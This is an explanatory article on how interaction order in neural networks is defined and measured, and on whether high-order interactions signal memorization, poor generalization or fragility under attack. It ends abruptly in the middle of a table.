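# Interaction complexity in neural networks and its links to memorization, adversarial vulnerability and generalization

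## What does it mean for a network to use a high-order interaction?

In a neural network, an interaction is an effect that several parts of an input have together on the output and that no smaller group of those parts has alone. The network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of example data. The trained network takes an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table and returns a score, for example how likely the photograph is to show a cat. Part of that score may come from single pieces of the photograph, part from pairs of pieces, and part from a combination of eight pieces that has no effect if any one of them is missing. The number of pieces in a combination is its order.

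According to one line of research, high-order combinations are the troublesome ones because a network learns them from accidents of its training data, they don't recur in new data, and an attacker can easily break them. If so, measuring them might help identify a bad model before anyone relies on it. Testing this requires measuring how much of an output comes from a given combination, which most of this research does by hiding parts of the input.

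### Hiding parts of the input

An input variable is a unit of the input that an experimenter can show or hide, such as a column in a table, a patch of an image or a word in a prompt. The experimenter decides what counts as a unit. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses ten image patches as the variables for image classifiers, ten words or phrases for language models, and nine parts (seat, handle, front wheel and so on) for a network that classifies three-dimensional motorbike shapes.

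A network needs a number for every input variable, so researchers mask a variable by replacing it with a fixed baseline value rather than leaving it out. The usual baseline is the variable's average over all samples, according to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (a DNN, or deep neural network, has many layers). To mask a word, Zhang and colleagues replace its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside a language model, with a baseline embedding meant to carry no information. To mask a motorbike part, they move all of the part's points to the center of the shape.

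None of these stand-ins is quite the same as a missing input. An average pixel, for example, is grey, and a classifier may well respond to grey. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, call choosing the best baseline values an open problem and note that the choice affects how many sizeable interactions the calculation produces.

v(T) denotes the network's output when the variables in the set T are visible and all others are masked. This output must be a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the logarithm of the odds of the correct answer, where 0 means even odds and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which ones stay visible. Ten variables give 1,024 masked versions of each input, which is manageable, but twenty-five give more than 33 million, so the studies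 use about ten fairly coarse pieces of the input as variables.

### The AND interaction

The AND interaction of a set S is the part of the output that appears only when every variable in S is visible, after subtraction of the effects of all smaller sets inside S. The formula is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where |S| is the number of variables in S. In words: take the output with all of S visible, subtract the outputs with one variable of S masked, add back the outputs with two masked, and carry on with alternating signs down to the fully masked input. The alternation keeps the sum from subtracting the same small effect several times over. For a pair it comes to I(ab) = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none).

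Suppose a network has three input variables, a, b and c, and gives the outputs in the second column below.

| Set | Output v with only this set visible | AND interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 2 | 0 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 5 | 3 |

Variable a alone gives an output of 1, and so does b. Together they give 2, which is just their sum, so the pair has no effect of its own. Variable c adds nothing by itself or when paired with either a or b. The effects of singles and pairs therefore predict an output of 2 for the full input. The actual output is 5, and the extra 3 is the effect of the triple: 5 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 3. Masking c lowers the output from 5 to 2 because it removes the triple's entire effect.

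The effects in the last column add up to 5, the output on the full input. Ren and colleagues prove that this is true in general. For every masked version of an input, the output equals the sum of the interaction effects among the variables still visible.

Their example from language is the phrase "take it easy", whose three words together mean "calm down" and push a network's output toward that meaning only when all three are present. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured such an effect in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. In one prompt, the words "strong" and "spatial" together added 0.87 to a language model's score for "variation" as the next word.

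Effects can also be negative, sometimes only because the variables are redundant. If a alone gives 1, b alone gives 1 and both together still give 1, then I(ab) is −1. Newer papers from the same research program therefore add OR interactions, which are effects that appear when at least one variable in a set is present. A single OR interaction of size 1 covers this case.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who can form coalitions might share what they earn. According to *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015), Lloyd Shapley derived the coefficients in 1953, and John Harsanyi interpreted them in 1959 as "dividends", meaning a coalition's surplus or loss beyond what its smaller coalitions account for. The quantity is still called the Harsanyi dividend, and the usual citation is *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative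 game* (Harsanyi, 1963). Ren and colleagues replaced the players with input variables and the earnings with the network's output.

The better-known Shapley value, which many tools use to credit single variables, splits each dividend equally among the variables in its set. In the example above, it assigns 2 each to a and b, and 1 to c. These values also sum to 5, but they no longer show that c has an effect only in combination with other variables.

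### Order and salience

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in its set. The example has two interactions of order 1 and one of order 3. Whether an order is low or high depends on the total number of variables, and there is no fixed cutoff. Order 6 is high when the variables are ten image patches.

Most of the 2ⁿ possible sets have effects close to zero in a trained network, so researchers keep only the salient interactions, those whose absolute effect exceeds a threshold. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 5% of the largest effect for the same input. Zhang and colleagues set it at 2% of the average difference between the network's outputs on full and fully masked inputs. This left an average of 10 to 79 salient interactions, depending on the model, and most of the networks had about 2,000 candidates. Both rules keep the same three interactions in the toy example,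 but the choice of rule can change the count in a real network, where many effects are near the cut-off.

A network uses a high-order interaction when a set of many input variables has a salient effect on its output for some input. This definition describes how the network's output depends on its input, and it does not require any single neuron to check for the whole set. Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the network as a whole, and they acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are only one way to describe what it computes.

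The order of an interaction also does not track how complicated a pattern seems to a person. Zhou and colleagues compare a small ball in an image with a large one. People recognize both equally easily, but the large ball covers more pixels, so a network that checks whether all the ball's pixels share a color uses a higher-order interaction for the large ball. Dividing an image into smaller patches can also raise the order of the same visual pattern.

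### Memorization, perturbations and backdoors

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) describes memorization as learning particulars of individual examples instead of patterns common to the data. For example, a network might label a training photograph correctly because of a smudge in its corner, which would not help it label new photographs. Large networks can even fit training data with random labels, where there is no pattern to learn. The usual symptom of memorization is a generalization gap, the difference between the loss (a measure of error) on test data and on training data.

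However, a correct answer to a training question does not prove that the model memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that saw the value of 2¹⁰⁰ in training and repeats it correctly. The model may have stored the digits or calculated them. Memorization is also not always harmful. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) cites work linking it to better generalization on data with many rare cases.

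An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. The attacker makes this change when the model is already in use, without altering its weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls the altered input an adversarial example. Because the attacker searches for a change that causes an error, a network can handle random noise of the same size well and still fail on an adversarial example.

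An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, by tampering with the training data or the model itself. The model then behaves normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. NIST's example is a square of white pixels that makes the model output whatever label the attacker wants. According to the NIST glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal operation for the attack to work. Ordinary test data are therefore unlikely to activate it.

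### The claim under test

The idea that high order is a mark of trouble contains three separate claims:

1. High-order interactions generalize worse than low-order ones. An interaction among many variables that has a clear effect on training data is less likely to have the same effect on test data.
2. Attacks disturb high-order interactions more easily. A small perturbation more often changes their effects or reverses their sign.
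3. The share of high-order interactions in a model therefore predicts whether the model will fail.

Zhou and colleagues argue directly for the first two claims and for a version of the last, that overfitted networks contain stronger high-order interactions than normal ones. The "therefore" needs its own support, because generalization and sensitivity to attack are properties of single interactions, while failure is a property of a model. A model can hold fragile interactions without failing. Two interactions of order 8 with effects of +2 and −2 add nothing to the output on the full input, even if each generalizes badly. A model can also fail with hardly any high-order interactions, for instance by classifying animals from the color of the background. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that pockets of memorization coexist with broad generalization in one system.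 If so, an average over the whole model could miss the pocket that matters.

The pattern is still reasonable to expect because few examples meet a condition on many variables. Suppose each variable takes the required form in half of all examples, independently of the others. A condition on two variables then holds in one example out of four, and a condition on ten holds in about one out of a thousand. A training set of a thousand examples would contain roughly one instance of the ten-variable condition, which is not enough to distinguish a rule from a coincidence.

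The number of variable combinations that could show a pattern by chance also grows quickly with the order of the interaction. Among 25 variables there are 300 pairs but more than three million sets of ten. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020) start from this count in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, and the networks they trained on pure noise learned high-order effects, all of them spurious. Order also affects how easily an attack can disrupt an effect. If a perturbation independently spoils each variable with a probability of 10%, an effect that needs one variable survives nine times in ten, while one that needs ten survives about one time in three.

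The argument's weak point is its assumption that variables occur independently. Eyes, nose and mouth appear together in almost every picture of a face, so an interaction among them is common even though it has three members. The argument depends on rarity, which high order does not always indicate. A low-order interaction can also be rare. For example, a patient's record number is a single variable, and a network that ties a diagnosis to it has memorized that patient with an interaction of order 1.

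Some tasks need many variables at once. A check on an eight-character password has to depend on all eight characters, and this interaction of order 8 holds for every future login. Lengerich and colleagues built a milder case by adding k random numbers to a collection of newsgroup posts, and a new category that was correct exactly when all k numbers exceeded 0.5. As k rose from 1 to 3, the best results came with less dropout, a training method that hides units at random and so weakens high-order effects. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report that models biased toward high order fitted data and captured structure better but generalized worse. However, they define "order" differently, as the number of other variables left visible while they measure the joint effect of a pair.

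Most of the direct measurements come from one group, led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Zhang co-wrote the papers by Ren, Zhou, Lou and Deng and the 2026 paper with Ren and Lou, and Zhou and colleagues count more than 20 papers in the whole program. The shared definitions make the group's results easier to compare, but a fault in the masking procedure would affect most of the evidence, so agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be. Lengerich and colleagues worked separately and split a network's output by how much of its variance each set of variables explains, without using the subtraction formula, so their results are a partial check on the group's.

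## How is interaction order measured, and do the measures agree?

The subtraction formula for AND interactions is one of several ways to divide a network's output by order. Researchers also combine AND with OR interactions, measure pairs of variables against backgrounds of different sizes, or expand the output into parities. All of these methods start from the same outputs v(T) on masked versions of an input. Although exact formulas connect the methods, they can assign very different orders to the same network.

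### Splitting the output into AND and OR parts

OR interactions cover redundant variables. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a movie "boring and disappointing", where either adjective alone is enough to make the review negative.

To allow for both kinds of interaction, Li and Zhang treat the output as the sum of two parts, v = v_and + v_or. The subtraction formula gives the AND interactions of the first part. For the second part, the formula is

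$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T)$$

where N is the set of all variables, so N∖T is what stays visible after masking T. The AND formula starts with everything masked and reveals the members of S, while the OR formula starts with everything visible and masks them. Apart from a minus sign, an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and visible states swapped, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*.

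The outputs alone don't determine how to divide v into the two parts. Li and Zhang start by assigning half of every output to each part. An optimizer then shifts amounts between the parts to minimize the sum of the absolute values of all the effects, which drives most effects to zero. The interactions may also miss the network's output by up to 5% of the gap between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input, because fitting every tiny irregularity exactly would need many extra interactions.

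The extracted interactions depend on the search. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) give a small function that can be described exactly either by three AND interactions and one OR interaction or by six AND interactions, because "x₄ or x₅" equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅ when both variables are 0 or 1. The second description contains two interactions of order 1, and the first contains none. The sparsity penalty is lower for the shorter list here, but in a real network the optimizer can stop at different lists that score about equally well. When Chen and colleagues ran the search from two starting points on BERT, a language model they used to classify the sentiment of sentences, the two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%.

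They address this by jointly analyzing several networks trained for the same task. For each set of variables, the new penalty falls mainly on the strongest effect in any of the networks, so the optimizer favors sets that all the networks can share. This increases the overlap between networks, but some of the increase comes from the penalty itself, so it is weak evidence that the networks compute the same things.

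### Pairs of variables in a context

The pairwise measure is the joint effect of two variables, i and j, averaged over backgrounds of a fixed size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Interactions of Different Orders*, define it as

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \underset{|S|=m}{\text{average}}\;\Big(\big[v(S+i+j) - v(S+j)\big] - \big[v(S+i) - v(S)\big]\Big)$$

where S runs over all sets of m other variables, and S + i is S with i added. The first bracket is the effect of revealing i when j is visible, and the second is the same effect when j is masked. The number m is the context order, and it goes from 0 to n − 2. In their example, i and j are the two eyes in a picture of a face, and the context consists of other parts of the face.

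Two steps connect this measure to AND interactions. First, every output v(T) is the sum of the AND interactions inside T. When these sums replace the four outputs in the formula, every interaction that lacks i or j cancels out. What remains is the sum of I(L ∪ {i, j}) over all sets L inside S. Second, the average over S gives each L a weight equal to the chance that all its members are in a random context of size m:

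$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \sum_{L} \frac{\binom{m}{|L|}}{\binom{n-2}{|L|}}\; I(L\cup\{i,j\})$$

With ten variables, the weights are as follows.

| Context order m | Weight of the pair itself (order 2) | Weight of each order-3 interaction | Weight of each order-6 interaction | Weight of the order-10 interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
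| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

High context order thus includes simple interactions at full weight. In the three-variable network of the previous section, whose only joint effect was a triple effect of size 3, the pair a, b has a joint effect of 0 when c is masked and 3 when c is visible. In a network with a pair effect of 3 and no triple effect, the pair's joint effect would be 3 in both cases. The pair's joint effect is therefore the same in both networks at context order 1 and differs only at context order 0.

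A large value at high context order therefore does not prove that high-order interactions are present. Low context orders are easier to interpret because interactions with more than m + 2 members contribute nothing at context order m. If the value changes with m, there must be some interaction of order 3 or more. If a joint effect stays at zero in small contexts and appears only when nearly all the inputs are visible, it must come from interactions with many members.

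The shape of a curve over context orders can also mislead, including the U-shaped curve that Deng and colleagues report for ordinary networks. Suppose a pair among ten variables has an effect of +1 and each of the eight triples containing it has an effect of −0.25. The pair's joint effect then falls steadily from +1 at context order 0 to −1 at context order 8, passing 0 at order 4. Its absolute value is therefore largest at the lowest and highest orders, even though no interaction involves more than three variables.

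The same caution applies to the networks that Deng and colleagues train to be "low-order". They penalize joint effects at context orders from 0.7n upward, where a pair counts as much as a set of ten, so the penalty acts on both small and large sets. The label "high-order" fits AND order better, because the penalty for those networks covers context orders up to 0.5n, where only small and medium-sized sets contribute.

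Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes orders and propose a purified version that subtracts the contributions of smaller sets step by step. For instance, the average effect of the triples containing i and j is I⁽¹⁾(i, j) − I⁽⁰⁾(i, j). This works only on the signed values of a single pair, so nobody can recover the separate orders from absolute values averaged over many pairs.

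*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives a similar formula for single variables, with a number t between 0 and 1 in place of the context size. One can read t as the chance that each other variable is visible. An AND interaction of order k then has weight tᵏ⁻¹, the chance that its other k − 1 members are all visible. Each order has a different power of t, so fitting a polynomial to the values at several settings of t separates the orders.

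### Fourier degree

A Fourier expansion writes any function v of n on/off variables as a weighted sum of parity terms, one for each set S of variables. It codes each variable as +1 when masked and −1 when visible. The parity term of S is the product of its members' codes, which is +1 if an even number of them are visible and −1 if an odd number are. The coefficient of S is the product of v and the parity term, averaged over all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input. The term's Fourier degree is the number of variables in S.

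In the Fourier expansion, an AND interaction of order k becomes 2ᵏ parity terms, one for every subset of its variables. The 0-or-1 indicator of a visible variable equals (1 − code)/2, and multiplying k such factors gives each subset a coefficient of 1/2ᵏ times the original effect, with alternating signs. An AND of ten variables with an effect of 1 therefore has 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024, with degrees from 0 to 10. About two-thirds of them have degree 4, 5 or 6, because most subsets of ten variables are about that size. The coefficients are small because the effect appears in only one of the 1,024 masked versions, and the expansion weights all versions equally.

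This expansion is close to the variance-based split that Lengerich and colleagues use. The two are the same when the variables are independent and each is on half the time.

AND effects are also more sensitive to noise than Fourier coefficients. Chen and colleagues prove that if the outputs on the masked versions have independent random errors with variance σ², an AND or OR effect of order k has variance 2ᵏσ². If the standard deviation of these errors is 0.5% of the gap between the full and fully masked outputs, the error in an effect is about 1% of the gap at order 2 and about 8% at order 8, well above the 2% cutoff for salience that Zhang and colleagues use. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ versions, so its error variance is σ²/2ⁿ at every degree. Some of the apparent instability of high-order interactions thus comes from adding and subtracting many outputs, and would appear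 even in a network that handled all orders equally well. The error margin in the sparse fit absorbs some of this noise.

Order and Fourier degree count the variables that act together, not how sharply the output changes with any one of them. A Taylor series writes a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of its variables. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the AND interaction of a set equals the sum of the Taylor terms that involve exactly those variables, whatever their powers. A function that oscillates a hundred times as one pixel gets brighter still has order 1 if it depends on nothing else. Research on spectral bias uses "frequency" for that kind of oscillation.

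### The same function can have several orders

The table below compares three functions of ten variables. The AND function gives 1 when all ten are visible and 0 otherwise. The OR function gives 1 when at least one is visible. The parity function gives +1 when an even number are visible and −1 when an odd number are.

| Function | AND interactions only | OR interactions only | Joint effect of any pair, by context order | Fourier expansion |
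|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | one, of order 10 | 1,023 of size 1, at every order | 0 up to context order 7, then 1 | coefficients of size 1/1,024 at every degree |
| OR | 1,023 of size 1, at every order | one, of order 10 | −1 at context order 0, then 0 | a large constant, plus coefficients of size 1/1,024 at every other degree |
| Parity | size 2ᵏ for every set of k variables | size 2ᵏ for every set of k variables | size 4 at every context order, with alternating sign | one coefficient, of degree 10 |

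An OR of n variables can be described exactly as either one OR interaction or 2ⁿ − 1 AND interactions, each with an effect of magnitude 1. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mentions a realistic case, in which a network recognizes sky when any of several patches is blue. The paper proposes removing such an OR effect first, as a single concept, and then counting the AND interactions in what remains.

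High order is not a reliable sign of fragility, even in the combined AND-OR description. An AND interaction over ten patches disappears when any one of them is masked, but an OR interaction over ten patches, which also has order 10, survives until all ten are masked. Zhang and colleagues and Ren, Zhang and colleagues add AND and OR interactions of the same order together when they chart interaction strength by order during training. A rise at order 8 in these charts could therefore come from interactions that break easily, interactions that tolerate a lot of masking, or both.

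The baseline values matter as much as the choice of expansion. For example, suppose a function multiplies three bits, each coded as +1 or −1, and all three are −1 in the input. If the baseline is +1, each single bit has an AND effect of −2, each pair has +4 and the triple has −8. If the baseline is 0, masking any bit makes the product 0, so the only AND interaction is the triple, with an effect of −1. The zero baseline gives a simpler result, but no real input contains a bit with the value 0, and the output of a network trained on real inputs might be unpredictable there.

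AND-only, OR-only and Fourier descriptions of the same masked outputs agree on the largest order with a nonzero effect. Converting between them replaces each variable by a linear function of itself, which leaves the number of variables in the largest product unchanged. This agreement has little practical value, because a real network has at least a tiny effect at nearly every order. Measuring how much of the output comes from high orders requires the sizes of the effects, which differ between the descriptions.

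### Exact matching and sparsity

Papers on AND and OR interactions often stress that the interactions reproduce every masked output, a property they call universal matching. This match is guaranteed, so it provides no evidence about the network. There are 2ⁿ masked outputs and 2ⁿ possible AND interactions, and the subtraction formula always finds the one set of effects that fits, even if the outputs are replaced with random numbers. Ren and colleagues note that the match also holds for any choice of baseline values.

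The research group itself raised the possibility that the interaction effect is "just a mathematical transformation" in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023). They respond by testing for properties that the formula doesn't guarantee: whether a few interactions account for almost all of the output (sparsity), whether the same interactions recur in different inputs and in different networks, and whether they consistently favor the same category.

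The measurements support sparsity. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input, depending on the model. They also kept only the 100 strongest interactions, added a constant, and compared the result with the network's outputs on all masked versions of the input. The fit had an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect. With ten variables, this means that about 100 effects approximate 1,024 outputs.

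This is good compression, but it doesn't predict anything new, because the procedure used those 1,024 outputs to find the interactions. The AND-OR fit also has about twice as many candidate effects as outputs, which makes it easier for the optimizer to find a short list.

The evidence that interactions recur across inputs also needs careful interpretation. For a network that detects eyeglasses, Zhang and colleagues found that 100 common interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a typical face. For motorbike shapes, the figure was 68.7%. Each face and motorbike had nine parts, which form only 45 singles and pairs. A list of 100 could include the AND and OR versions of all 45, so high coverage is less surprising if most salient interactions involve only one or two parts.

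Ren, Gao and colleagues prove that sparsity follows from three conditions:

1. No interaction has more than M members, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average output rises as more variables become visible.
3. The average output does not collapse under masking. With m′ of m visible variables left, at least a fraction (m′/m)ᵖ of it remains, for some constant p.

Under these conditions, the total effect at each order grows roughly like a power of n, while the number of possible interactions grows like 2ⁿ. This limits the number of salient interactions unless positive and negative effects of the same order almost cancel. Ren, Gao and colleagues checked the second condition on 1,000 sentences with three language models, and it held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model. The value of p was around 0.9 to 1.5. The models averaged about 29 to 51 salient interactions per sentence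 out of a possible 1,024, below the theoretical limits of about 184 to 293. Sentences that failed the second condition averaged about 43 to 80, still a small share of the possible total.

The first condition excludes very high orders, so the theorem cannot be evidence that networks avoid them. Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a pattern that fails when any one of 100 variables is masked would be overfitted, and by showing that high-order effects in language models are usually close to zero. When they compare their results with the theoretical limits, they set M to 9, which excludes only the interaction among all ten words of the ten-word inputs.

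The newer analysis by Zhang and colleagues does not use a cap on order. It requires the average output to rise smoothly with the number of visible variables. Because positive and negative effects can cancel in an average, the limit on the number of salient interactions includes a factor for how much of the total effect remains after cancellation. Zhang and colleagues measured this factor instead of deriving it. It averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image models, and it was above 0.1 for most inputs.

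Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases in which sparsity can fail, including random noise in the output, periodic functions and parity, which they don't regard as a typical classification task. Their theorem thus covers networks whose confidence grows steadily as they receive more of the input, but doesn't establish whether sparsity holds in tasks where every variable matters at once.

### Baseline values and the choice of variables

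A poor baseline value can add many lower-order interactions to a single high-order one. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the function w(x − 2)(y − 3) at the input x = 3, y = 4. The right baseline values are 2 and 3, because either one makes the product zero. With them, the only interaction is the pair, and its effect is w. With baseline values of 1 and 1, the same function has a constant of 2w, single effects of −4w and −3w, and a pair effect of 6w. These still add up to the correct output, w, so an exact match does not show that the baseline values are right. A product of this kind with m′ wrong baseline values can produce up to 2 to the power m′ interactions, and all the additional ones have lower order than the true one.

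An image network has no such obvious zero point. If the baseline only blurs a bird's forehead, some information about the forehead remains, and part of the effect of "forehead, eyes and beak" shows up as an effect of "eyes and beak". A flat patch can also add something new, such as an edge. Ren, Zhou and colleagues scored several baselines by adding the share of the original effects that remained after masking to the share that masking created, so lower scores are better.

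| Data | Zero | Average | Blur | Conditional distribution | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The conditional method fills in masked variables with values that are plausible given the visible ones. The average value, which is the usual choice, did better than zero, blurring and the conditional method on the digits but worse than all three on the photographs. A baseline that works for one kind of data may therefore work poorly for another.

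The group addresses this problem mainly by learning the baselines. An optimizer adjusts the baseline values to make the interactions weaker and fewer, on the reasoning that a wrong baseline adds redundant ones. In the version by Ren and colleagues, the values start at the average and may move only a little. This reduces the leftover effects, but sparsity is weaker evidence about the network when the baseline was tuned to produce it.

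A more independent check applies the method to functions whose interactions are already known. Ren and colleagues ranked the interactions it found by strength and compared the top ones with the true ones. The overlap was 100% for the functions themselves and 97% to 98% for two small networks trained to imitate AND-OR functions. The method can therefore recover known interactions in simple cases, but these tests don't show which baseline is right for a photograph.

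The choice of variables is a separate source of error. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer of the network into a grid of 25 blocks and analyze the ten with the highest average activation. The other 15 stay visible throughout. The measured effect of a set of selected blocks therefore also includes the effects of all larger sets formed by adding always-visible blocks to it, which follows from a property in Li and Zhang's technical note. For example, an interaction among eight blocks, three of which are in the selected ten, is measured as an interaction of order 3. If the ten blocks were chosen at random, only about one in 200 interactions of order 5 would fall entirely within them and be measured at its true order.

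For language models, Zhang and colleagues choose meaningful phrases by hand and count each one as a single variable, even if it has several words. This lowers the measured order, since any interaction among the words within a phrase counts as an effect of order 1.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues pick ten image patches at random, which avoids favoring the most active parts of the image, but the computation required still limits them to ten. Computation also affected the test of the sparsity conditions for image models, for which Zhang and colleagues merged neighboring blocks into 13 larger variables covering the whole grid. They had counted salient interactions among ten single blocks, so the test and the count used different variables for these models.

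## Are high-order interactions the ones that fail to generalize?

In the image classifiers tested so far, high-order interactions recur in new data less often than low-order ones. When two networks learned from separate halves of the same image collection, they shared over 70% of their first-order effect but only about a third of their sixth-order effect. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from memorization, because there are far more possible sets of input variables at order 6 than at order 1, so two networks are less likely to agree by accident, and measurement errors grow with order.

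### Comparing training data with test data

Zhou and colleagues compared the interactions a network uses on training data with those it uses on test data. For every training image in one category, such as the digit 7, they measured the effect of each set of m variables, and then averaged over the images. They did the same for the test images. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two averages for set number i, the similarity at order m is

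$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Positive and negative effects have separate entries, so an effect that changes sign counts as no overlap. Identical lists score 1. If two sets have average effects of 2 and 1 in training but 1 and 1 in testing, the score is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.67.

The test used two seven-layer networks for census records and television news data, and three standard image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-11 and ResNet-20) for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Low-order interactions usually had more similar averages in training and test data than high-order ones did. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with OR interactions included and with harder image datasets, including bird photographs, and found that similarity again fell steadily as order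 rose.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean overfitting. If an interaction's effect varies a lot between images, its average over a limited number of images is imprecise, so two averages will differ even if both come from test data. Two lists of independent, normally distributed noise score about 0.17. High-order effects vary more when the input changes slightly, so their scores should be lower whether or not the network overfits. Comparing two random halves of the test data would show how low the score gets without overfitting.

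### Wrong labels and the detour

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately produced overfitting. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels wrong. No general pattern explains a wrong label, so a network can fit it only by memorizing something about that image. As the share of wrong labels rose, high-order interactions grew stronger relative to the gap between the network's outputs on full and fully masked inputs.

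To call one particular 7 a "3" and still get the other 7s right, a network needs a condition that this image meets and the others don't, which probably involves many patches. The experiment is therefore good evidence that memorization can produce high-order interactions, but weaker evidence that they come mostly from memorization. Networks trained on correct labels also have high-order interactions, and adding wrong labels doesn't show where those came from.

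In a third experiment, they trained a five-layer network on ten binary variables. The correct output was 1 if all m variables in a chosen group were on, and 0 otherwise. The network usually learned the interaction directly when the group was small, but when it was large, the network first learned a mixture of low-order interactions, then moved to higher orders, and only later dropped the low-order ones it had learned by mistake.

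Zhou and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions are harder to learn and therefore less likely to generalize. The first claim follows from the experiment, but the second doesn't, because the training data contained all 1,024 possible inputs, leaving no unseen inputs on which the network could fail. Learning a large group early also reduces the error only slightly. An AND of ten variables is on for only one input in 1,024, so a network that always outputs 0 already has a mean squared error below 0.001. If training stopped halfway through the detour, the mistaken interactions would be the low-order ones.

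### A comparison model trained on the test data

The main criticism of this evidence came from the same research group. *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that the experiments with wrong labels and noisy inputs "lack sufficient rigor" because neither identifies which particular interactions generalize. Checking for each interaction in the test data would require searching many samples, which is especially demanding for text.

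A proposed shortcut for testing whether an interaction generalizes is to train a second network, the comparison model, only on the test data. The researchers then give both networks the same input and extract the salient interactions from each. An interaction in the first network counts as generalizable if it is also salient in the comparison model and has the same sign there.

He and colleagues applied this to four image classifiers trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, another trained on bird photographs, and four language models that classified the sentiment of movie reviews. High-order interactions generalized less well "in most cases". But the paper is an unfinished draft, with the placeholders "Appendix ???" for the extraction procedure and "Appendix XX" for the experimental details. It also says no model had more than a billion parameters, but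 it lists Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 1.7 billion and 8 billion.

Choosing how many comparison models to use is another difficulty. A single model may miss patterns that are in the test data, so He and colleagues also tried several and counted an interaction as generalizable if any of them had it. Under this rule, adding models can raise the share of interactions counted as generalizable but not lower it. He and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between generalizable and non-generalizable interactions, and that an interaction found in only one of many comparison models is a doubtful case.

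Zhang and colleagues split the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half, trained a separate VGG-16 classifier on each half, and treated the second half as the test data.

| Interactions in the first network | Share of their effect that the comparison model has too |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | over 70% |
| Order 6 | 32.75% |
| Positive, all orders | 42.7% |
| Negative, all orders | 31.6% |

These are shares of total effect, so one strong interaction counts for more than several weak ones. Positive interactions raise the score of the correct category, and negative ones lower it.

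Because both halves come from the same collection, the experiment measures whether an interaction recurs in another sample of similar images. If both networks classify animals by the background, the method would count the background interactions they share as generalizable, even though these fail when the background changes.

Conversely, an interaction that two networks don't share isn't necessarily memorized. Networks can learn different but equally good combinations of patches just because they started from different random weights. Training two networks on the same half of the data from different starting weights would show how much disagreement arises this way. If they also shared only a third of their sixth-order effect, the low overlap between networks trained on different halves would not be evidence of memorization.

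### How much sharing would chance produce?

With ten variables, only ten interactions of order 1 are possible, because AND and OR are the same for a single variable. At order 6 there are 420, because each of the 210 sets of six variables has an AND and an OR version. Suppose the comparison network has five salient interactions at each order, chosen at random and with random signs. An interaction in the first network would then have a match by chance at the following rates.

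| Order | Possible interactions | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
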